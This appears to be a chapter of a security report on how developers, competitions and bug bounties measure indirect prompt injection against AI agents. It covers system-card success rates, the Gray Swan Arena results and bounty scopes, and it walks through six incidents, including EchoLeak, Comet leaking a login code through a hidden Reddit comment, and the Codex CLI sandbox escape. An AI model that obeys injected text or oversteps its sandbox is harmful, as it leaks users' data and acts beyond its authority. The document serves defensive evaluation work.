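Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attacks separately for each surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. Anthropic ran these tests before release, both on the model alone and with probes, a safeguard that checks each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, both with extended reasoning switched on. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The brackets show the number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once.

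| Model and surface | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |

The success rate per attempt fell by more than 90% from one model to the next on both surfaces, with or without probes. The improvement in coding was smaller when measured by scenario. Without probes, a persistent attacker could still succeed in about a third of the coding scenarios.

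The probes cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding but by less than 30% in computer use. The number of vulnerable computer-use scenarios rose from seven to eight, presumably by chance, since an attack that rarely works may succeed in one set of 200 attempts and fail in the next. The probes made successful attacks rarer in computer use but didn't reliably protect any scenario from an attacker who keeps trying.

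With extended reasoning off, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 17.44% of coding attempts, more than twice the rate with it on. In computer use, however, the rate was slightly lower with it off. A company that tests an agent with one reasoning setting and releases it with another could easily misjudge the risk.

The coding attacker was weaker than it appears in the table. It learned on these 40 scenarios by attacking earlier models and was then tested against the newer ones, whereas the computer-use attacker trained directly on its test cases. Opus 5's low rate in coding may therefore be partly because attacks developed against older models do not transfer well. Dhouib and colleagues' warning about failed attacks applies here too, although this attacker often succeeded against Opus 4.8.

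Anthropic ran largely the same tests before releasing Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded in more than half of the coding scenarios. As that release shows, a company can find a weakness, judge it acceptable and go ahead. When an attack later works on a product, outsiders can't assume that the company's tests missed it.

### Zero successes in a browser

Anthropic has its own adaptive test for products that use a browser, such as its Claude in Chrome extension. The test has 129 environments excluded from model training. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, and a program in each one checks whether the attack succeeded.

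Every environment in this test contains hostile text, unlike a sample of ordinary tasks. The test therefore measures how often attacks succeed once the agent encounters them, but not how common those encounters are.

The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic's browser figures for Opus 4.8 show that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

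The result for Opus 5 is impressive, but 129 scenarios don't support the suggestion in The Decoder's headline that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Anthropic curated the environments and built the attacker, and nobody outside the company can tell whether zero successful attacks means that the agent is very resistant or that the attacker was too weak. A stronger attacker might still succeed, as GPT-Red did in scenarios where humans had failed.

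Anthropic's results for another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, can be compared with an independent test. In *BrowseSafe++*, an attacker with up to 64 attempts succeeded on 30.7% of browser tasks against Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports a success rate of 2.25% per attempt in computer use, with reasoning on and no probes. In that test, the attacker succeeded at least once in four of the 14 scenarios, or 29%, which is close to the outside result. The closeness is partly luck, because there were so few scenarios and the tasks were so different. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent conflict between vendors' low figures and researchers' high ones comes from what each side counts.

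### The same outside benchmark in two system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which draws on attacks people wrote during a public competition. The attacks are designed to make agents do irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data, in coding, computer use and other work with tools. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers.

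Anthropic used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The results give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5%.

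The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also show that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 3.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20%. A test that happened to leave out the easier scenarios would have made the model look far safer.

OpenAI's own figures don't suggest that Anthropic treated it unfairly, although Anthropic has an interest in a benchmark on which its own models do best. On a larger set of 1,810 attacks, OpenAI reports 27.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is worse than the 20.0% in Anthropic's card. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5% with safeguards enabled.

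Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol's two results, 20.0% and 27.0%, show how much the set of attacks, or some other detail of the set-up, can matter. The companies also used different protections. Anthropic tested Claude without its additional safeguards and tested competitors through their public services, which may include safeguards.

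Both companies replayed attacks collected earlier, so the 15 attempts use different texts from a fixed set, and the attacker doesn't learn from one attempt to the next. Anthropic also chose its 1,130 attacks because they had worked on several models. This makes the comparison between models fairer but favours weaknesses that models share, so an attack that works only on Claude would be less likely to be included. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because participants in the competition had attacked that model when writing the texts.

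Tests of this kind also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own prompt injection tests from its system cards for the same reason. In its account of GPT-Red, OpenAI describes several indirect prompt injection benchmarks as saturated because its latest model resists more than 97% of the attacks. It is sensible to stop using a benchmark to compare models at that point, but an attacker who keeps trying can still get through.

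### What the companies disclose

Google DeepMind published an early detailed account of such testing in its 2025 report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The report describes automated adaptive attacks that ran continuously against successive versions of Gemini. The attacks tried to make a model with access to tools send out a user's private information. Some defences that had done well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones, and the researchers warned that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure. They also trained Gemini 2.5 to resist the kinds of attacks they had found.

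Since then, disclosure has become more detailed, but unevenly. In February 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates by surface, by number of attempts and by whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat presented it as a rare case of a developer publishing such numbers. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also divides results by surface, covering coding, computer use and browser use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for Claude Fable 5.2, which also has a section on prompt injection.

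| Account | Target | Success rates | Split by surface | Safeguards on and off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Atlas | Browser agent | None | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red | Several models, a vending agent, a coding agent | Mostly for models | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Model, with safeguards in the Gray Swan test | Per attack, and within 15 attempts | No | No |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Model, with and without probes | Per attempt and per scenario | Yes | Yes |
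| Gavish, on Google Workspace | Gmail, Docs and other products | None | No | No |

Reporting results separately for each surface helps customers judge the risk of the one they plan to use. Attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, and an average that included the 7% rates for coding and computer use would have hidden this. OpenAI averages its Gray Swan results across coding, computer use and other tools, so customers can't tell whether the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra comes mainly from one of them.

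A company that discloses more also looks worse at first. Readers can find in Anthropic's card the 13 coding scenarios in which Opus 5 failed, while the account of Atlas gives no failure rate. The missing rate is not evidence that Atlas was safer.

### Testing a model and testing a product

Most of these figures are for models, but customers use products, and a product's safeguards can change the results substantially. In the browser tests of Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. Another company that built a browser agent on the same model without equivalent safeguards could expect a rate closer to 31.5%.

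When Anthropic launched its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, after a research preview, it reported testing several models in three configurations: alone, with the old safeguards, and with improved safeguards. The attacker adapted by trying and combining techniques already known to work. With a test like this, a company can tell whether a new version of its product is safer because of the model or because of the safeguards around it.

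Anthropic adds another layer, called auto mode, in some products. The probes check what comes into the model, while auto mode uses a classifier to check the model's tool calls and block potentially dangerous ones. Anthropic says an attack must defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their failures were independent, only one attack in 100 would get past both. But text that makes a theft look like part of the user's task might get past both layers at once, so a company has to test them together to know how many attacks they stop.

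A model's good results also may not carry over to a product because of how the product is built. The vending agent could change prices and place or cancel orders, and these permissions determined what GPT-Red could gain. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a version of Codex, its coding agent, in ten data-theft scenarios. It found that GPT-Red was more effective and used less text than an ordinary model given the same task. That version of Codex ran on the small GPT-5.4 mini, so the result is weak evidence about Codex with a stronger model.

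The companies in this section are also unusual because they make the models, employ specialists in attacking them, and can afford to train an attacker on a scale that few of their customers could match. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed did not even have an ordinary benchmark. The attacks that OpenAI or Anthropic used in training can give such a team a more resistant model, but the team still has to test the tools and permissions it adds.

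## What outside attackers find in competitions and bug bounties

Companies that attack their own products can also invite outsiders to try, usually through a competition or a bug bounty. In a competition, the organisers build the scenarios, decide what each attack must achieve, and record every attempt, including the failures. In a bug bounty, researchers choose what to attack, and the company sees only the attacks they report.

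Competition organisers tell entrants that an agent will read a certain email, so the entrants only have to write text that successfully attacks the agent. Bounty hunters also have to find a way to get their text to the agent, so bounties are better suited to finding structural exploits.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

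The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a graphical interface. Each begins with a prepared conversation in which a user has asked for something ordinary. In one, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. To succeed, the participant must get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

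In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users mostly read the final answer and can't realistically check a long log of tool calls. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether the answer gave any sign of the attack. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion.

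This requirement lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its answer passed the second check in only about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, compared with its reported rate of 0.5%. The higher figures are the better measure for harms such as a stolen password or a deleted file, because the agent usually can't undo the harm even if it admits what it did.

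Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the conversation so far, knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, and saw how the agent responded. A real attacker would first have to discover details such as the identifier of the target email. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters, and they ran most models without extended reasoning. But participants could place only one text in one location, and the agent took only one turn, so the competition did not cover attacks that build up over several exchanges.

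Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That bound is reasonable for ordinary criminals, but a more skilful attacker with the same access could do better.

### Results by model and surface

Participants successfully attacked every model. Across 37 scenarios, excluding four pilot scenarios, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 against Claude Opus 4.5.

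No one broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the other 24 scenarios, but that does not prove they are safe. The model received about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 320 per scenario. By the rule of three, 320 failures would still be consistent with a success rate of almost 1%. Participants could also move freely between scenarios, so the scenarios that looked hardest may have received fewer attempts than average.

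Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8% of attempts), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lower because those scenarios used transcripts from real coding agents, which may resemble developers' safety training data. If so, artificial scenarios could make an agent look more vulnerable than it is in normal use.

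Models also differed in which surfaces they failed on most. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts, while most other models did worst in tool use. A company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant.

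### More attempts kept producing more successes

The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. It would have leveled off if participants had been exhausting a small set of weaknesses. Because it didn't, a tester would have had no natural point at which to call the search complete.

The straight line shows the number of successful attacks, many of which were near copies. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with a few words changed counted as new. One participant submitted 63 almost identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The line is therefore only weak evidence that new kinds of attack kept appearing at the same rate, though it is good evidence that working texts are plentiful.

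For several models, successful attacks began to accumulate faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have discovered effective strategies at that stage and then reused them. A campaign that stopped at 4,000 attempts per model could have missed them.

The top 50 participants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. If largely the same people led in both, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, so persistence explains their share of the successes at least as well as skill does. However, four of the five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with minimal changes each came from a single participant.

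A company that had recruited a small red team of ten people at random from the 464 would have had about a 32% chance of getting none of the top 50. Even a team with several of the top 50 would probably not have included the person who wrote the 63 attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues classified the attempts by 27 strategies, and each attempt used about four on average. The strategies' success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%. Only one strategy ranked among the three most effective on more than one surface. Replaying the best attacks on email assistants against a coding agent would therefore be a poor test of the coding agent.

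### Attacks on strong models also work on weak ones

The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B 53% of the time and on Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% of the time.

Whether an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that develops its attacks on a cheap, weak model may therefore learn little about a product that runs on a strong one.

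These figures are uncertain because forty-four attacks is a small sample. Participants could also adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on another, which makes attacks look more transferable than they otherwise would. The organisers judged each attack only once during the competition. When they repeated attacks against the same model, many failed, so a single result doesn't reliably show how often an attack works.

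### Earlier competitions and a live bounty

Gray Swan ran a larger competition in 2025. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that participants held more than two million chats in a month with 50 agents built on models from ten developers. They made every agent break its rules and recorded 60,000 violations. Zou gives the rate as one violation in 25 chats, although these totals imply about one in 33. Attacks did not have to stay hidden, and the competition did not include coding or computer use. Microsoft and its partners also ran LLMail-Inject, a contest in which participants sent hostile emails to a simulated email assistant.

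Developers now use similar events to test new models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic describes a week-long live bug bounty that it held with Gray Swan. Expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking models whose names the organisers concealed. The event had 11 new scenarios, with four for tool use, four for coding and three for computer use. The Claude models used extended reasoning but had none of the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products. Other companies' models ran in their normal public configuration.

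Anthropic calls this a bounty, but it worked like a competition because the organisers chose the scenarios. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded against three Claude models.

| Model | All surfaces | Tool use | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 0% | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 0.83% | 3.3% | 0.45% |

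The rate was 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 14.29% for the most vulnerable model in the event. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied overall, but Opus did better in tool use and Sonnet in coding. Anthropic does not report how many attempts each model received, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The bounty's 0.19% isn't directly comparable to the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena. Each red-teamer in the bounty could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so they had little to gain from reusing a text that had already worked. In the Arena, small variations on a working text could count as further successes and raise the rate.

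The bounty's human experts also succeeded much less often than Anthropic's automated attacker. The automated attacker succeeded in about 7% of coding and computer-use attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, while the experts succeeded in 0.41% and 0.07%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the scenarios were different and the automated attacker had trained on its own scenarios.

An event like this can test only the models that are available while it runs. Anthropic left out Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because it had withdrawn them in response to a US export control directive.

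### What bug bounties pay for

Ordinary bug bounties run for longer and cover real products, but their rules determine which attacks researchers have a reason to look for. OpenAI has the most explicit rule on hostile content. In March 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, including its browser agent and ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, 2026). The researcher must show that the text makes the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. The programme pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

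The rules of the AI bug bounty programme Google launched in 2025 are easy to misread. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope. Yet OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two indirect injections among Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One unlocks a door through Google Home, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

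The two reports are compatible if Google pays for the harm an injection causes rather than for the injection itself. A researcher would then earn nothing for getting Gemini to say something odd, but would be paid for using the same trick to open a door. Google (2023) applied a similar standard to attacks on training data, which qualified only if the model's output changed the state of a victim's account or data. Gavish also says Google rewards researchers who discover new attacks using indirect prompt injection.

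Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injections that affect only the person who writes them. It pays according to severity, and rates an injection "critical" if it can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection, compared with $30,000 for some conventional flaws. A report that fits several categories earns the highest of their awards.

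Copilot for consumers and Microsoft 365 Copilot have separate bug bounty programmes. The Microsoft 365 programme covers the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, which reads organisations' email and documents. Microsoft opened that programme only to participants in a live hacking event, from 17 February to 18 March 2026.

Anthropic's standing bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its policy excludes issues with model responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but Anthropic invites people to report these by email. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic has nevertheless paid for at least one prompt injection flaw, giving $100 for an attack on one of its coding tools.

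| Programme | Is indirect prompt injection in scope? | Harm the researcher must show | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Yes | Harmful action or data leak, at least half the time | After release |
| Google, AI bounty | Only through the harm it causes | For example, a harmful action or data theft | After release, plus events with unreleased features |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes, if it affects someone else | Security impact on another user | After release |
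| Microsoft, 365 Copilot | Yes, if it affects someone else | Data theft or privileged action | After release, during a one-month event |
| Anthropic, standing bounty | Not named in the exclusions, and paid for once | A flaw in infrastructure or code | After release |

### Which attacks researchers look for

A bug bounty collects a sample of the attacks that skilled people expect a company to pay for. Suppose a researcher expects to spend 40 hours on a product, values their time at $50 an hour, and has a one-in-five chance of getting a report accepted. The work is worthwhile only if the reward is at least $10,000, more than OpenAI's safety bounty or Microsoft's usual prompt injection category offers. If the work takes four hours and has an even chance of success, $400 is enough.

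Low rewards favour attacks that are quick to find. But some researchers look for attacks because they want public credit, which Microsoft may give even when it pays nothing, or because they enjoy the work. AI tools have also reduced the work needed to find attacks.

Companies can change these incentives. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). At its 2025 live hacking event, Microsoft paid a bonus for serious prompt injection flaws.

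A bounty also leaves no record of failed attempts. If a company receives no reports about its email agent for six months, a thousand people may have tried and failed, nobody may have tried, or someone may have found an attack that did not meet the rules. The rule of three can't be applied here because it requires the number of trials. The Arena's organisers have that number, though the Arena can't reveal much about routes they did not think of.

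Competitions are a cheap way to collect many attacks on a known route, while bounties pay much more for each complete attack on a real product. At Google's first live hacking event for AI, in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is about $5,700 per report. The Arena's prize fund works out at about 15 cents per attempt, or less than $5 per success.

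### Gaps left by the rules

OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time excludes some dangerous attacks. If a hostile email succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who gets 100,000 agents to read it would hijack about 10,000 of them, but a researcher who reported it would not qualify for a bounty. The Arena's results suggest that such attacks are common, since many successful texts failed when the organisers retried them.

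Google's focus on harmful actions and data theft also leaves out attacks that distort what an AI system writes, for example by promoting a product. Much of the hostile text on the live web has this aim. A researcher who shows that a web page can bias an agent's shopping advice may earn no reward for reporting a common attack.

Microsoft excludes attacks that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user. Its event for 365 Copilot also excluded flaws caused by insecure design in user-created agents. Many companies build agents on a large vendor's platform, and under this rule they have to find their own design flaws.

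The more basic problem is that bounty reports come too late to inform the decision to launch. Microsoft requires a flaw to work on the latest version of the released product. Reports can still protect users from then on and improve the tests for the next release. Google, for example, adds attacks from its bounty to the catalogue it uses to generate new test attacks, according to Gavish.

Some outside testing happens before launch. Google's live events, for example, have included unreleased features. Anthropic also included the results of its live bounty in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier programme that gave researchers early access to a new safeguard and offered them up to $25,000. That programme was for jailbreaks, but it is evidence that a company can run a paid bounty before release. The main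 drawbacks are probably delay and the risk of leaks.

### Why companies exclude some attacks

The exclusions have sensible reasons. Google does not consider a reward programme the right way to deal with problems in a model's content, though it still wants people to report them. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information anyone could find with a search engine. For flaws outside its listed categories, it looks for a direct path to user harm and a specific fix.

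Flaws in how an agent connects to other systems are easier to fix individually than flaws in how it responds to text, since a company can restrict where an agent sends files but can't block every phrase that might work. Microsoft does not normally pay for reports of a vulnerability type if it is already investigating broad mitigations for it. This rule avoids paying repeatedly for variations on one problem, but it also gives researchers less reason to find out whether the mitigation will cover every variation.

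Companies also have to review the reports they receive. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software because of a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which it said were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Although this was not Google's AI bounty, a programme that paid for any successful injection could easily have the same problem, since a language model can reword an attack endlessly. Requiring attacks to be reliable and harmful reduces the reviewing work, but probably excludes some useful reports.

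### Do outsiders find what internal tests missed?

There is good evidence that outsiders find flaws in products that companies have already tested, but it is less clear how often internal tests had missed them. Google's Tokyo event is the strongest example from the bounties. When Google launched its AI bounty later in 2025, SecurityWeek reported that the company had paid more than $430,000 in total for flaws in AI products. If that total includes the Tokyo event, nearly all of it was paid for a few days of organised attacks. Invited experts working intensively apparently found far more than volunteers did under the ordinary rules.

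Gavish says Google reproduces each new vulnerability and checks it for duplicates, so the reports that earned rewards were probably new to the company. But Google does not say how many of the 70 involved prompt injection. Some may also have been about features that Google's own teams had not finished testing.

The Next Web reported that Google, Anthropic and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid bounties for prompt injection attacks on coding tools that people were already using. None of the three published an advisory, so other companies had less chance to add the attacks to their own tests. A bounty is imperfect evidence that internal testing failed, since the company may have known about the weakness but underestimated it until someone demonstrated the harm.

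Competitions allow a more direct comparison because people and programs can attack the same scenarios. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people found attacks that an automated search had missed. GPT-Red also found many attacks that OpenAI's human testers had missed. People and automated attackers evidently miss different attacks, so a company that relies on only one will probably miss some that the other could have found.

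## What analyses after incidents show was missed

When outsiders find a serious flaw in an agent product, they often publish an account of it after giving the company time to respond. The flaw may also receive a severity score out of 10 and a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Unlike a success rate, such an account traces one attack through the whole product, from the text or click that started it to the harm it could do.

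Six cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to compare. In all six, researchers or users demonstrated a flaw, and there is no public evidence that criminals exploited it. Microsoft fixed one flaw, Cursor fixed one in its code editor, and OpenAI fixed one in its coding agent Codex. The fixes for the other three are incomplete, unclear or missing.

### Strangers' text that the model obeyed

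Aim Labs, a security research group, named a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot "EchoLeak". Copilot answers questions by searching a user's email and files. An attacker only had to send the user an email containing instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and leak internal data without the user clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" because text from an outsider led the model to use data that the outsider had no right to see.

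Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw CVE-2025-32711 in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3.

Microsoft had evidently expected attacks of this general kind. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, the attack got past a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a list of permitted web domains. The list failed because one of the permitted domains could relay data elsewhere. The model misjudged the email, but the data could leave only because the link filter and the domain list, both ordinary software controls, also failed. Fixing either one would have blocked that route, whatever the email contained.

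The second case concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reported that anyone able to comment on a Reddit post could attack a user who asked Comet to summarise the page. In their demonstration, a hidden comment led the agent to open the user's Gmail, read a one-time login code and post it as a public reply. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The harm depended on the agent's ability to use the user's logged-in accounts freely and to post in public.

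Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but their account is specific enough that Perplexity could have disputed it. They blame Comet for giving the model the page's text without separating it from the user's request. Labelling the page's text more clearly would have helped only to the extent that the model respected the labels. They also ask whether an agent needs access to someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. Restricting that access would have stopped this attack even if the model had obeyed the attacker's comment.

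Perplexity released a first fix two days after Brave's report of 25 July 2025, but a retest the next day found it incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, so Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that similar attacks still worked. In October, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib described a new attack that used faint text in screenshots that users asked Comet about. The agent still had access to the user's accounts, which the next attack could use. Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection since 2022, could not tell from Brave's account whether Perplexity had fixed the October flaw.

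### Software that trusted the wrong thing

Cursor's agent can run commands on a programmer's computer. Users could give it an allowlist of commands to run without asking. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, found that Cursor let certain commands run without approval even when the allowlist was empty. These commands looked harmless, but they could alter settings that other programs rely on, so a familiar command that the user had approved could then run an attacker's code. The attacker's text could be in any web page or document that the agent read.

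Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. The agent now asks for approval when Cursor's software cannot classify a command. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* confirms that the flaw affected an automatic mode with the allowlist switched on, and that version 2.3 fixed it.

Cursor also now discourages users from relying on allowlists. It had told HiddenLayer (2025), a security company that reported a separate flaw, that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary". If Cursor's developers always saw it that way, they had less reason to test whether an attacker could get round it. Users who saw an approval box for every unlisted command could easily have assumed that the allowlist was a security boundary.

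Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox that should let it change files only in the folder where the user started it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) explains that, because of a bug, Codex could take this limit from a folder path that the model had generated, so the model could alter which files it was allowed to change. Text from a stranger could cause this by influencing the model's choice of folder, but so could an ordinary model error.

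Codex could then write files and run commands outside the project. The sandbox still blocked network access, so an attacker would have needed another way to get data out. CIRCL's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025) credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the bug. OpenAI published its advisory on 19 September 2025. The corrected version sets the sandbox's boundary based on where the user started the session.

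Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, did not check whether a person or a program had clicked the button that started its tasks. The button was on Anthropic's website, and the extension had nine preset tasks, including three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. A hostile extension with access to that website could therefore click the button and start a task. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this by examining the code.

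By default, the user still had to approve the task, but in a mode called "Act without asking" it ran immediately. Manifold Security, whose researcher Ax Sharma found the flaw, raised the severity rating from 7.7 to 9.6 for that mode. An attacker would need some way to collect what Claude read, but not every task depends on that. TechRadar reports that one of the nine tasks could modify sales leads in Salesforce.

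A malicious extension with access to Anthropic's website would be a serious problem even without the flaw, since it could probably read the user's conversations there. The flaw made this worse by also giving the extension a route into the user's email and documents.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, which another company, LayerX, had found in April. Anthropic had responded to LayerX by limiting other extensions to the nine preset tasks, so they could no longer give Claude instructions of their own. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not patched the forged click.

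The remaining case comes from the launch week of ChatGPT Atlas. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user's demonstration of a web page whose buttons secretly replaced the contents of the clipboard. The agent could click one during a task, and a user who later pasted from the clipboard could end up on a site that steals passwords. Any website owner could build such a page, and the harm reached the user through the clipboard they shared with the agent. OpenAI hardened Atlas against prompt injection in December 2025, but it is unclear whether the update covered this problem. The company later scheduled the browser to close on 9 August 2026.

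| Case | Who could supply the hostile input | What made it harmful | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email the user | Access to internal data, and a permitted domain that relayed it | Model and software |
| Comet | Anyone who could comment on a web page | The user's logged-in accounts, and public replies | Model, with broad permissions |
| Cursor | Author of any content the agent read | Commands that ran without approval | Software, reached through the model |
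| Codex CLI | Anyone whose text influenced the choice of folder | Writing files and running commands outside the project | Software |
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension | Access to email, documents and calendar | Software |
| Atlas clipboard | Owner of any website | A clipboard shared with the user | Software |

### Why a better model score would not have exposed these flaws

A model that followed instructions only from its user would still carry out the forged task in Claude for Chrome, because Anthropic had written the request and it arrived as if the user had chosen it. In Atlas, the model would still click the button, since clicking buttons is part of using the web. In Codex, it could still pick the wrong folder by accident and move the boundary of the sandbox.

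The same model would block the attack on Cursor because it would ignore the hostile text that the attack had to start with. The faulty approval check would still be there, but a test that recorded only whether attacks succeeded would count zero successes and miss the fault.

A more resistant model can make this sort of flaw harder to find. Suppose one hostile text in 100 contains instructions to run a kind of command that the approval check wrongly lets through, and testers make 1,000 attempts. They have a 99% chance of seeing the check fail at least once if the model follows half of all hostile texts, but only about a 5% chance if it follows 0.5% of them. Testers can avoid this problem by sending commands straight to the check, as in ordinary software testing, so that the result doesn't depend on the model.

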